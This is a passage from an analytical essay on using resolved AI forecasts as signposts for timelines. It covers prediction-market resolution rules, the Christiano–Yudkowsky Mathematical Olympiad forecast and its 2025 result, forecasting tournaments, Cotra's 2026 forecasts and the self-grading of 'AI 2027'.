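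Precise criteria occasionally produce absurd results. The commenter who described the Kalshi market says that Metaculus quite often resolves questions on what most people regard as a technicality, contrary to a fairly clear common-sense answer. The commenter also finds the average Manifold market far too vague, but thinks many people would stop writing questions if they had to match Metaculus's precision.

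For questions that might be among the most important 1 percent on the site, Metaculus can appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with the authority to choose the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. A council can reject the warship that hits a fishing boat, and can accept a system that clearly passes a test whose details have changed. Resolution Councils suit AI signposts because nobody writing in 2026 can foresee what AI systems will look like in 2035.

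However, forecasters then have to predict the judge as well as the event. Before Chen's ruling in January 2024, traders gave Alexander a 62 percent chance of winning by the end of 2023. That number combined the chance that a model could draw the pictures with the chance that Chen would be lenient about a bell, and readers couldn't separate the two. When Chen passed only two pictures, some traders were furious. A judge can reduce this problem by ruling on sample cases before the question opens. If Chen had graded DALL-E 2's pictures in June 2022, traders would have known how strict Chen would be about details such as the color of the ball.

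Language models could make such rulings cheaply. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that resolving a question is closer to checking facts than to forecasting, since the event has already happened or not. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) studied disputed markets on Polymarket with a trading volume of $972 million, where holders of a particular digital token vote on contested outcomes. Models reliably reproduced the final votes but were poor at predicting which markets would end in a dispute. They may therefore be more useful for resolving questions than for warning writers about unclear drafts, though agreement with a vote doesn't prove that the vote was right.

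FutureSearch's automatic judge gave the wrong result for 4 of the 100 questions that a person checked, and two of those 4 should have been annulled. The three Gemini agents that did most of the judging would not have annulled any of the 1,499 questions, partly because they accepted search results without checking whether the criteria allowed those sources. Failing to annul is a serious fault in a judge of signposts, because Jonas should lower his probability after a no but leave it unchanged after an annulment.

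When a judge can't be sure, resolving to a probability preserves more information than annulling. Suppose a judge examines a disputed test and puts the chance that the AI really passed at 75 percent. If the dispute tells Jonas nothing else about timelines, he can combine his two planned beliefs:

0.75 × 75% + 0.25 × 33.3% = 65%

The same calculation would be wrong if the judge resolved the question to 75 percent because the AI had certainly done three-quarters of the task. Jonas only stated how likely complete success was under each hypothesis, so he has no likelihood ratio for partial success. Christiano covered partial success in his Olympiad bet from the start by saying that a silver or bronze medal would not change his view, though he still had to clarify other terms in 2025.

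## The Mathematical Olympiad gold medal as a signpost

Few AI signposts have had both a published forecast and a settled result. Christiano's forecast about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was settled in July 2025. The public record covers every stage, including how he arrived at his numbers and how people argued over the terms.

### The contest and the Grand Challenge

The Olympiad dates from 1959. Each country sends up to six students who have not started university, and they get three problems and 4.5 hours on each of two days. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics (roughly, the mathematics of counting and arranging things). Each is worth seven points, for a total of 42, and contestants must write complete proofs. About half of them win medals and about 8 percent win gold, according to Luong and Lockhart (2025), who announced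 Google DeepMind's result that year.

The jury sets the medal boundaries after the marking, so nobody knows in advance how many points a gold will take. *IMO medal boundaries* describes a long debate over where to set them. Between 2020 and 2025 the gold cutoff ranged from 24 to 35 points, according to Manifold's *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026*. Four complete solutions, worth 28 points, would have won gold in 2021 but in none of the other five years. The cutoff tends to rise when the problems are easy, so a gold medal shows that a contestant beat most of the others, but not necessarily that they solved a very hard problem.

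The IMO Grand Challenge invited researchers to build an AI that could win gold under contest conditions. The AI had to receive the problems and give its answers in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. Its developers also had to make it open source before the first day of the contest. A trader in Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market on Christiano's forecast, explained that this early release let outsiders be sure the AI had not seen the problems. But the open-source requirement has nothing to do with mathematical ability, and a company with a valuable model has little reason to meet it.

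### How the two forecasts came about

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a near-term event on which their views of AI differed. Yudkowsky first named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, or a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers either, and thought the $10 trillion model would come only after the most dangerous period passed. They also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction too, but found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time.

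Forecasts about the Olympiad could at least be checked within four years. Christiano, who had been at the 2008 contest, first said that an AI gold medal was well over five years away and put the chance of one by the end of 2025 at less than 4 percent. Within the week, after looking up actual problems and medal cutoffs, he had raised that estimate to 8 percent and put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at 4 percent.

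No AI result prompted that change. In 2025 Christiano called his low forecast a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He added that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the prediction that Yudkowsky disagreed with most, and that he himself had probably kept his final forecast of 8 percent too low because he wanted to stay consistent. The forecast therefore partly tested Christiano's judgment of how hard Olympiad problems are.

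Yudkowsky gave AI at least a 16 percent chance of meeting the Grand Challenge. He then noticed the open-source condition, which he called a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could make a prediction fail even if the ability existed. So he restated the forecast as a more than 16 percent chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. This avoided the obstacle but left out the contest date set by the Grand Challenge.

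Christiano published both forecasts in February 2022, after OpenAI had announced progress on formal mathematics problems, and invited Yudkowsky to make any last changes. Many readers were more optimistic than either man. One commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gave a probability of 30 percent, and Christiano believed that most people working in deep learning would give more than 16 percent. The new Manifold market still stood at 40 percent after a trader had bet it down from 58. Christiano admitted he was uneasy about holding the more unusual position.

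### Defining the hardest problem

Christiano was more confident in the 4 percent estimate than in the 8 percent one. He thought a program might solve problems 1 and 4, which are usually the easiest, along with geometry and some standard kinds of algebra. A program could win gold if just one of the four contests had mostly such problems and a low cutoff. He expected programs to remain unable to solve hard combinatorics problems, which require new ideas specific to each problem.

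He would have preferred to pick the hardest problem after seeing each exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead.

Commenters replied that the committee chooses problems that are hard for people, not for machines. Problem 3 of the 2005 contest, for example, has a one-line proof for a program that can rewrite an expression as a sum of squares. The committee might also choose a problem that closely resembles a theorem already in a formal library. Christiano then estimated that there was perhaps a 10 percent chance that the hardest problem in at least one of the four contests would be a three-variable inequality, which a machine might be able to solve. He thought a serious attempt would solve it about half the time. This route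 alone therefore has a 5 percent chance of success, more than the 4 percent he had given to all ways of solving the hardest problem.

He suggested improving the definition by ranking these inequalities lower in advance, or by asking an expert who hadn't seen the results which problem looked hardest for a machine. Another commenter proposed betting on all six problems, which would have made a definition unnecessary. Christiano was willing to reformulate the forecast if Yudkowsky wanted to bet on it, but Yudkowsky never did, so the weak definition stayed.

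### The terms Christiano clarified in 2025

By 2025 many people had bet play money on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, and Christiano posted a long list of clarifications in its comments before that year's contest. He would concede if a credible public announcement showed that an AI built before July 15, 2025 had solved enough of the 2025 problems for a gold.

Only complete solutions would count, as in the Grand Challenge, but he did not plan to argue over whether a proof deserved six points or seven. The AI could write in ordinary language or in a formal one. If people translated the problems for it, the translation could not give a human contestant any real help. An AI writing in ordinary language could draft as many proofs as it liked, but it had to choose one for marking.

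The system had 4.5 hours for each day's problems. Christiano also said what he would assume if a company reported times only for solved problems. If the system solved problem 4 almost instantly and another problem that day in two hours, he would count both, because splitting the remaining time equally gives each of the day's other two problems 2.25 hours. If the second solution had taken three hours, he would not count it. If a company wouldn't say how long an expensive system had run, he would assume that it had taken too long.

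"Built before the contest" meant that the software and computers existed and somebody had chosen the settings. A company could not try a hundred systems and report the best, but one system could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches. Success by any company would be enough, which left some room for luck. If a hundred companies each had an independent 1 percent chance, at least one would succeed 63 percent of the time.

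In doubtful cases, Christiano would resolve the question to his own probability that the proofs would have earned a gold if a capable team leader had argued for them before the jury. He would lean towards no if a proof was so long that no contestant could have written anything like it.

Christiano called the deadline the largest point of confusion. His 8 percent estimate was for an AI built before the contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the end of 2025. Christiano said he would have given about 10 percent if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until December. He hoped Yudkowsky would accept the earlier date, but wrote that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on a late attempt, "we just weren't predicting the same event".

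That possibility worried traders because the market would resolve yes if either man acknowledged a success. In *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, one trader predicted that by December every model would have trained on the published solutions, that some company would claim to have filtered them out, and that one of the two men might believe it. Other traders wanted to run a new model on the 2024 problems and settle the market early. Christiano ruled that out and said he would judge only the 2025 contest.

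### The results of 2024 and 2025

At the 2024 Olympiad, Google's systems solved four of the six problems and earned 28 points, a silver-medal score one point below the cutoff for gold. They took two to three days, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, so they would have exceeded Christiano's time limit even with a higher score.

Problem 6 was one of the four that Google's systems solved, but this did not contradict Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem. Problem 6 was a functional equation, a kind of algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so under his second exception problem 3 counted as the hardest. Google's systems did not solve problem 3. He made the exception because he believed combinatorics would be harder for machines, and on this exam he was right.

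According to Manifold, the market rose to about 70 percent after the silver and had reached 82 percent by early 2025. It then fell to 45 percent shortly before the 2025 contest.

On Saturday, July 19, three days after the second session, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. Google DeepMind announced the same result on July 21. Both models scored 35 points, exactly the cutoff for gold, and neither solved problem 6. Scientific American reports that only 26 of the 630 contestants did better than OpenAI's model, five of them with perfect scores.

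| Christiano's condition | OpenAI and Google in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Enough complete solutions for a gold | Five complete solutions, for 35 points |
| 4.5 hours for each day's problems | Both companies said they kept to this limit |
| One proof marked per problem | One submission each |
| Defensible grading, by the company if necessary | Three former Olympiad medallists graded OpenAI's proofs; Olympiad markers graded Google's |
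| System fixed before the contest | Outsiders couldn't check, but Christiano had promised the benefit of the doubt to attempts made within a week |

Some people doubted the procedure. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to comment on AI results whose methods the companies had not disclosed in advance, because students who might miss a bronze under normal rules could win gold if, for example, their team leader submitted only the best of six attempts. GDN Online reports that the Olympiad's committee graded and certified Google's result, but the certification may have meant less than it sounds. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives walking around the closing party with laptops, asking markers to evaluate proofs on the spot, and says that no formal rules governed AI's participation. These are good reasons to want better procedures next time, but both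 companies published their proofs, which were correct.

### How the market settled

OpenAI's announcement sent the Manifold price to 93 percent. A commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* later wrote, "The market has now resolved to yes, with Paul confirming." Nobody had to settle the dispute over the end of 2025, because either man's acknowledgement was enough and both results came within days of the contest.

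Some saved copies of the market's page show "N/A" and a resolution date of December 9. The N/A most likely belongs to a sweepstakes version that Manifold had also opened, rather than being an annulment of the market itself. A comment explains that the sweepstakes version closed because the criteria weren't good enough for one. Another copy with the same date, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, shows people still trading and discussing a model that came out in early 2025, so the date must be in December 2024, seven months before the contest.

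Another market, on whether any AI would win a gold medal in the Olympiad by the end of 2025, went the other way. It had a trading volume of about $1 million, and its sources for deciding the result were the Grand Challenge and another prize for AI mathematics. Late trades on Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* priced a yes at a tenth of a cent, presumably because the traders saw that neither source would declare a winner. Yudkowsky had been right to worry about the open-source condition, because somebody who used this market as a signpost would have concluded that AI did not win gold in 2025, although two companies reached the gold score that year.

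### The 2026 contest

The 2026 Olympiad took place in Shanghai. The gold cutoff was 29 points, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and seven of the 666 contestants had perfect scores. Two Chinese AI systems also had perfect scores: Huawei's Celia and a model from the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote). Xiaohongshu described a stricter procedure than the year before, in which companies received the problems only after the students had finished, had a time limit, and sent their solutions to the organisers for grading. An American investor then gave the problems to four other leading models, and The Standard reports that all four scored 42 out of 42.

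Full marks make it unnecessary to argue about which problem was hardest. Students' scores from two strong teams suggest that it was problem 3, though two teams can't represent the whole field. The six members of the United States team, which came second, averaged 4.5 points out of seven on problem 3 and 5 on problem 6, according to the official scores in IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). The British team averaged 1.3 and 1.8.

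An open-source gold is even harder to confirm. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Richard Chen, 2026) reports that RedNote promised to release its model "in the near future", which would be too late for the Grand Challenge. Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* (2026) reports that a cheap model with downloadable weights scored 30 points, one above the cutoff. However, Cline, which makes coding tools, kept the best score from several attempts at each problem, which Christiano's rules forbid. The model would also miss the cutoff without partial credit, because a total of 30 points can include at most four complete solutions, worth 28.

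AI companies now use the contest as a routine test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated eight days after the contest's second session, lists the 2026 Olympiad among more than thirty evaluations.

### Whether the 2025 gold was informative

Before the 2025 contest, the research group Epoch AI published *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an essay on how to interpret the possible results. It distinguished results that would make headlines from results that would show something new. Epoch AI gave a 70 percent chance that AlphaProof, Google's specialised system from 2024, would win gold, mostly because the exam might have few hard combinatorics problems. The group said that a gold of that kind would give little reason to revise views of AI's mathematical ability.

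Three weeks after the contest, Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that this was roughly what had happened. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the United States team. His *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) puts a medium problem at 25, the lowest rating at which students on the best teams might conceivably struggle, and treats 50 as the effective maximum.

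| Problem | Rating | Subject | What it takes from a person | What the AI models did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | A single insight | Got there with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Long, uninteresting work | Did the work |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Doing the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Checking many cases | Took the same route as people |
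| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Doing the obvious thing | Took the same route as people |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Creativity, abstraction and a long proof | Failed to find even the right answer |

An Olympiad normally has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. This one had five problems rated 25 or below, which has happened in only one other contest since 2000, and a sixth that reached 50, as only two other problems have in that time. So the contest tested AI on five problems well within its range and one far outside it, with none in between.

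AI had already solved harder problems than these five. In 2024, AlphaProof solved one rated 40, and in May 2025 Google announced that an earlier version of its winning model had solved one rated 30 from the United States national contest. The best model already on sale solved problem 3 of the 2025 Olympiad in one of four tries and came close in two others.

Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little that looked creative. Problem 1 is about covering a triangle of points with lines. A person can see that if the triangle is big enough, one of the lines must run along a side, and that removing it leaves the same problem for a smaller triangle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion, apparently because they couldn't picture the triangle.

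The essay does concede one real achievement, reliability. With a single submission and no software to check proofs written in ordinary language, each model still produced five proofs without a logical gap. Epoch AI points out that many other fields have work that experts can recognise as good but is hard to check automatically.

This concession is larger than it seems, because AI that solves a problem only occasionally is much less useful for a job than AI that solves it on demand. A system that solves each of five problems half the time, independently, will solve all five only 3 percent of the time. To have an even chance of solving all five, it must solve each one about 87 percent of the time. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on new competitions, reports that the models on sale before the contest scored below 40 percent on the exam. OpenAI's and Google's gold-medal systems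 scored 83 percent.

The kind of system that won is another reason to think the gold was informative. Christiano's main worry had been that a traditional theorem prover would get gold in a year with a low cutoff, and a win by such a specialised program would have been weak evidence about AI in general. Instead, both winners were language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs. OpenAI said that its model used general-purpose methods, with little work specific to the Olympiad. Greg Burnham, who wrote both Epoch AI essays, said on the day of OpenAI's announcement that he hadn't expected language models to improve at proofs so soon.

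The winning models may have been less general than that suggests. Luong and Lockhart say that Google gave its model a collection of good solutions and some hints on how to approach Olympiad problems, and the only account of OpenAI's methods came from OpenAI itself. Sceptics also argued that mathematics is a poor test of whether a model can do work that is hard to check, since a proof can in principle be translated into a formal language and verified.

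The disagreement is partly about what to compare the gold medal with. Epoch AI compared it with what AI could do in May 2025, so the gold added little. Christiano's rule compared it with what he expected in February 2022, when AI could barely do Olympiad problems. Under the full rule, someone who trusted Manifold's 45 percent estimate would already have moved from 25 to 31 percent before the contest, so a gold could add at most nine more points.

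The 2026 result passes Epoch AI's test more easily, because full marks required solving problems on which some of the world's best students scored badly. It came one year after Christiano's deadline.

### Whether anyone made the announced update

Christiano's rule called for a smaller update if AI won gold in only some of the years and didn't solve the hardest problems. That is almost exactly what happened. AI won gold in one year out of four and failed on problem 6, the hardest by his definition. The 40 percent that people usually quote therefore never applied in full. He gave no number for the smaller update, so any figure between 25 and 40 percent would be consistent with what he wrote.

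He doesn't seem to have published one. The closest thing is a remark in the same clarifications, made before the contest, that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. That suggests he had already changed his view somewhat. He had also said in 2022 that a gold medal would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general, and he doesn't seem to have returned to that either.

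Yudkowsky earned the one bit of credit, but he hadn't announced how he would update, so there is no commitment to hold him to. Christiano's 4 percent forecast on the hardest problem did well but earned him no credit, because Yudkowsky had given no probability to compare it with. If Yudkowsky had said 8 percent, Christiano would have gained about 0.06 bits.

Burnham came closest to following a rule he had published in advance. He said before the Olympiad that a gold on an easy exam would change little. Afterwards, he showed that the exam was easy and concluded that little had changed. But his rule was about AlphaProof winning gold, and he had not said in advance how much to update if a language model won it instead.

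## What the resolved forecasts show

The Olympiad gold came sooner than Christiano expected, but one event can't show whether forecasters generally underestimate the pace of AI progress. A larger sample comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and AI experts failed to persuade each other about the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants answered 172 questions on AI, climate change, nuclear war and other threats, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025.

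### The tournament's AI questions

Four of the resolved questions were about AI's performance on tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 7.2% | 25% |
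| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, especially the superforecasters. Under Christiano's scoring, the experts beat the superforecasters by about 6 bits over the four questions. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally and treated the results as independent would give the experts 65 times as much weight. But the results aren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them.

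Over all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Climate technology may be part of the reason. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

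Individual participants did much better than a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done badly on AI test scores. Still, anyone who wants credit for forecasting a signpost should first check where the current trend leads, which Barnett admitted he had not done before his bet.

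### Whom to trust about distant dates

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-run risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. This gives little support for trusting people's forecasts about 2050 because they were right about 2025. Near signposts would be especially useful if they could identify whose long-run forecasts to trust.

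One explanation is that people with different views of the distant future often make similar forecasts about the near future. If two such people both gave the Olympiad gold an 8 percent chance, their forecasts were equally accurate, though the medal can still change their timelines by different amounts.

The tournament was a weak test of this idea. Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI, and the most and least accurate groups of participants were just 0.18 standard deviations apart, so any correlation with skill would have been hard to detect. It also compared accuracy with views on risk rather than on dates.

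A later survey did compare forecasters' accuracy with their timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the forecasts of 421 people, mostly fairly junior, whom the website AI Digest recruited around the end of 2024. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. That half predicted faster progress on benchmarks than the rest but was about as accurate. The people with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

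Epoch AI notes that Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away, and *AI 2027* co-author Eli Lifland differ partly over how much benchmark scores mean. When forecasters disagree about that, a benchmark score can't show which of them to believe. It is safer to update one's own timeline when a signpost resolves, using a ratio written down beforehand, than to adopt the timeline of whoever forecast the signpost best.

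### A Millennium Prize problem, fourteen years early

Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts took part. Their median answer was 60 percent (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). A quarter of the experts said more than 81 percent, and another quarter said less than 30 percent.

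AI then helped to solve two of the problems within eleven weeks. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) puts the cost of computing and electricity at $10 million or more. On November 20, Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took him and Anthropic's AI about six weeks. Alpöge supplied the initial strategy, which complicates the Marcus–Brundage bet, but this forecast's wording, "substantially assist", allows for a human contribution.

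The prizes themselves will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait, and OpenAI says it won't apply for a prize. If the panel's question had been about winning the prize, it could not resolve before late 2028.

The experts can hardly have expected the event so soon, even though a forecast of 60 percent looks good now that it has happened. If the chance had been the same every year, 60 percent over fifteen years would mean about 6 percent in the first year. Even a forecast of 81 percent would mean only about 10 percent in the first year. Many experts probably expected the chance to grow as AI improved, which would make their first-year figure even lower. The question asked for one probability and one deadline, so a yes in 2026 scores the same as a yes in 2039.

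The surprise is clearer among forecasters who gave earlier deadlines or dates. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of this kind. Todd, who was on the institute's panel, had put the chance at 7 percent by the end of 2027. Taylor, however, records a 2024 forecast that was not too slow, which predicted with 60 percent confidence that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025.

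Todd gives two reasons for the 7 percent. One was expecting slower progress on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with known answers. The other was expecting a wider gap between solving such problems and having new ideas. The second mistake matters more for timelines, because anyone who believed in that gap would have discounted every high score in mathematics.

### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

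Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, came third among the 421 people in the survey about 2025. In January 2026, Cotra published forecasts for the end of that year on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Three of them were for quantities with a clear trend. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks. The second is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do software tasks that the best model completes half the time. The third is the December revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, multiplied by twelve.

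| Measure | When Cotra forecast | Cotra's median for December 2026 | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index | 154 | 169 | 174 (November) |
| Time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | Roughly 12 to 24 hours (July) |
| Annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $100 billion without xAI (July) |

The index has passed the forecast. *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, listed Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November. The time horizon value is a rough figure from Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), which explains that the best models had reached the top of METR's measuring scale. Cotra had foreseen this possibility, since the upper end of the forecast range was a horizon too long for METR to measure. By early March, Cotra considered the 24-hour forecast too cautious.

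The revenue figure will probably pass $110 billion too. By Todd's account, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion by July, and Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year in September. The year before, Cotra had predicted $17 billion for the three companies, which reached about $30 billion. Both forecasts implied that revenue would grow a little less than fourfold in a year. In 2026, revenue more than tripled by July, even without xAI.

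Cotra also named ten tasks and gave AI about an 80 percent chance of doing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year, and a 20 percent chance of doing each of the five harder ones. Cotra checked them on August 13 in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Subject | Easier task | Harder task |
|---|---|---|
| Video games | Finish a Pokémon game like a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2*: not done |
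| Organising | A child's birthday party: unclear | A wedding with 100 guests: far from done |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film: close | A festival-quality short film: not done |
| Game design | A passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | An excellent long one: not done |
| Mathematics | The hardest 2026 Olympiad problem: done | A paper for a top journal: done "in spirit" |

Cotra's percentages implied that AI would do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December. By August, with more than four months left, AI had done three of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than expected.

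In January Cotra had also given a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. The early successes did not automatically raise that estimate. Cotra had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Ease of specification would matter for work like the party and the wedding, which involve guests and suppliers.

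### How *AI 2027* graded itself

The scenario *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 with dated predictions, which the AI Futures Project grades by pace. A pace of 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. In early 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put the overall pace of the measurable predictions at about 0.65 and judged most of the descriptive ones on schedule.

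Test scores lowered the scenario's grade. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by the middle of 2025, but the best score by then was 74.5 percent. AI was also speeding up AI research less than predicted. But OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion.

The project then used the grade to revise its dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030. This update rule is usable, but it assumes that the scenario has the right events in the right order and is wrong only about their speed.

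The measured pace depends on which predictions are counted and how they are averaged. If the graders had averaged individual predictions instead of categories, the pace would have been 0.75, or 0.84 by the median. They preferred categories because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the range to between 0.7 and 0.9 in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they had also dropped some of the older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

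In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI accounted for most of the increase. Even the most aggressive version of their model, which was less than three months old, had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at under 4 percent. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

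AI speeding up AI research drives the whole scenario, so this measure deserves more weight than a benchmark score. It had also been among the measures furthest behind in both earlier gradings. But it is much harder to observe than revenue, and METR would not have been surprised by a true overall speedup anywhere from 1.3x to 3x.

### Benchmarks and effects on the world

Cotra says the conventional wisdom is that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate how useful AI will be. If so, a forecaster should expect signposts based on tests to arrive early and those based on deployment to arrive late. The table below checks this against fifteen group forecasts: those on the tournament's four AI questions, ten from the survey about 2025, and one by the expert panel. A forecast counts as about right if it was very close to the result or if the group favoured the correct side of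 a yes-or-no question.

| Kind of forecast | Too slow | About right | Too fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores and contests | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Revenue and use at work | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Public concern about technology | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The resolved forecasts support the first half of the conventional wisdom, mainly because of the tournament. In the survey, which looked only a year ahead, the median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40 percent forecast, 40.7 actual) and for RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They were too low for a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual) and a computer-use test (60 forecast, 72.6 actual), and too high for SWE-bench Verified (88 forecast, 80.9 actual). The survey may have done better than the tournament because its horizon was shorter, or because its respondents followed AI closely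 and mostly expected rapid progress.

Contrary to the second half of the conventional wisdom, the forecasts for AI revenue and use at work were too low. The survey's median forecast for the AI companies' revenue was $16 billion, about half the actual figure. The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that tripling the correct one would still have given only about $19 billion. According to Todd, most panel members expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7 percent.

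Forecasts about society and politics have more often predicted faster change than occurred. The survey's respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did. The largest error that *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* found in *AI 2027* was also about public attention, although the update suggests that a different poll question might have shown more change. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI projects by mid-2026, which has not happened.

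In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in a 2021 essay about the years to 2026 by Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason in notes to themselves, AI assistants and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He wrongly predicted a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological camps. Trends in computing power help with the first kind of forecast but are of little use for the second.

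Unlike the groups' forecasts, individual predictions tended to overestimate progress. Of the twelve predictions about 2025 that Taylor graded, nine expected too much, one expected too little, one was partly correct and one was correct. The nine overestimated test scores as well as deployment. One claimed that an AI agent would replace half of white-collar jobs within six months, and another forecast a score of 75 percent on a benchmark where the best score was about 37. Taylor notes that people who expect AI to be impressive are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Anyone correcting for past errors therefore needs to know whether a forecast is a panel's median or one person's bold claim.

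### Early-resolution bias

The table of fifteen leaves out forecasts whose dates have not arrived, even where AI has already exceeded them. For example, the panel's median expert expected a score of 75 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, and AI reached 94 percent by September 2026. Including such cases would make forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress more than they do, because a question about whether AI will do something by 2040 can resolve yes at any time but can't resolve no until 2040.

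Suppose that in January 2026 forecasters give AI a 50 percent chance of reaching each of 100 milestones by the end of 2035, and that they are exactly right. AI reaches five milestones a year, and the questions about the other 50 resolve no at the end of 2035.

| At the end of | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Share of resolved questions with a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| 2031 | 30 | 0 | 100% |
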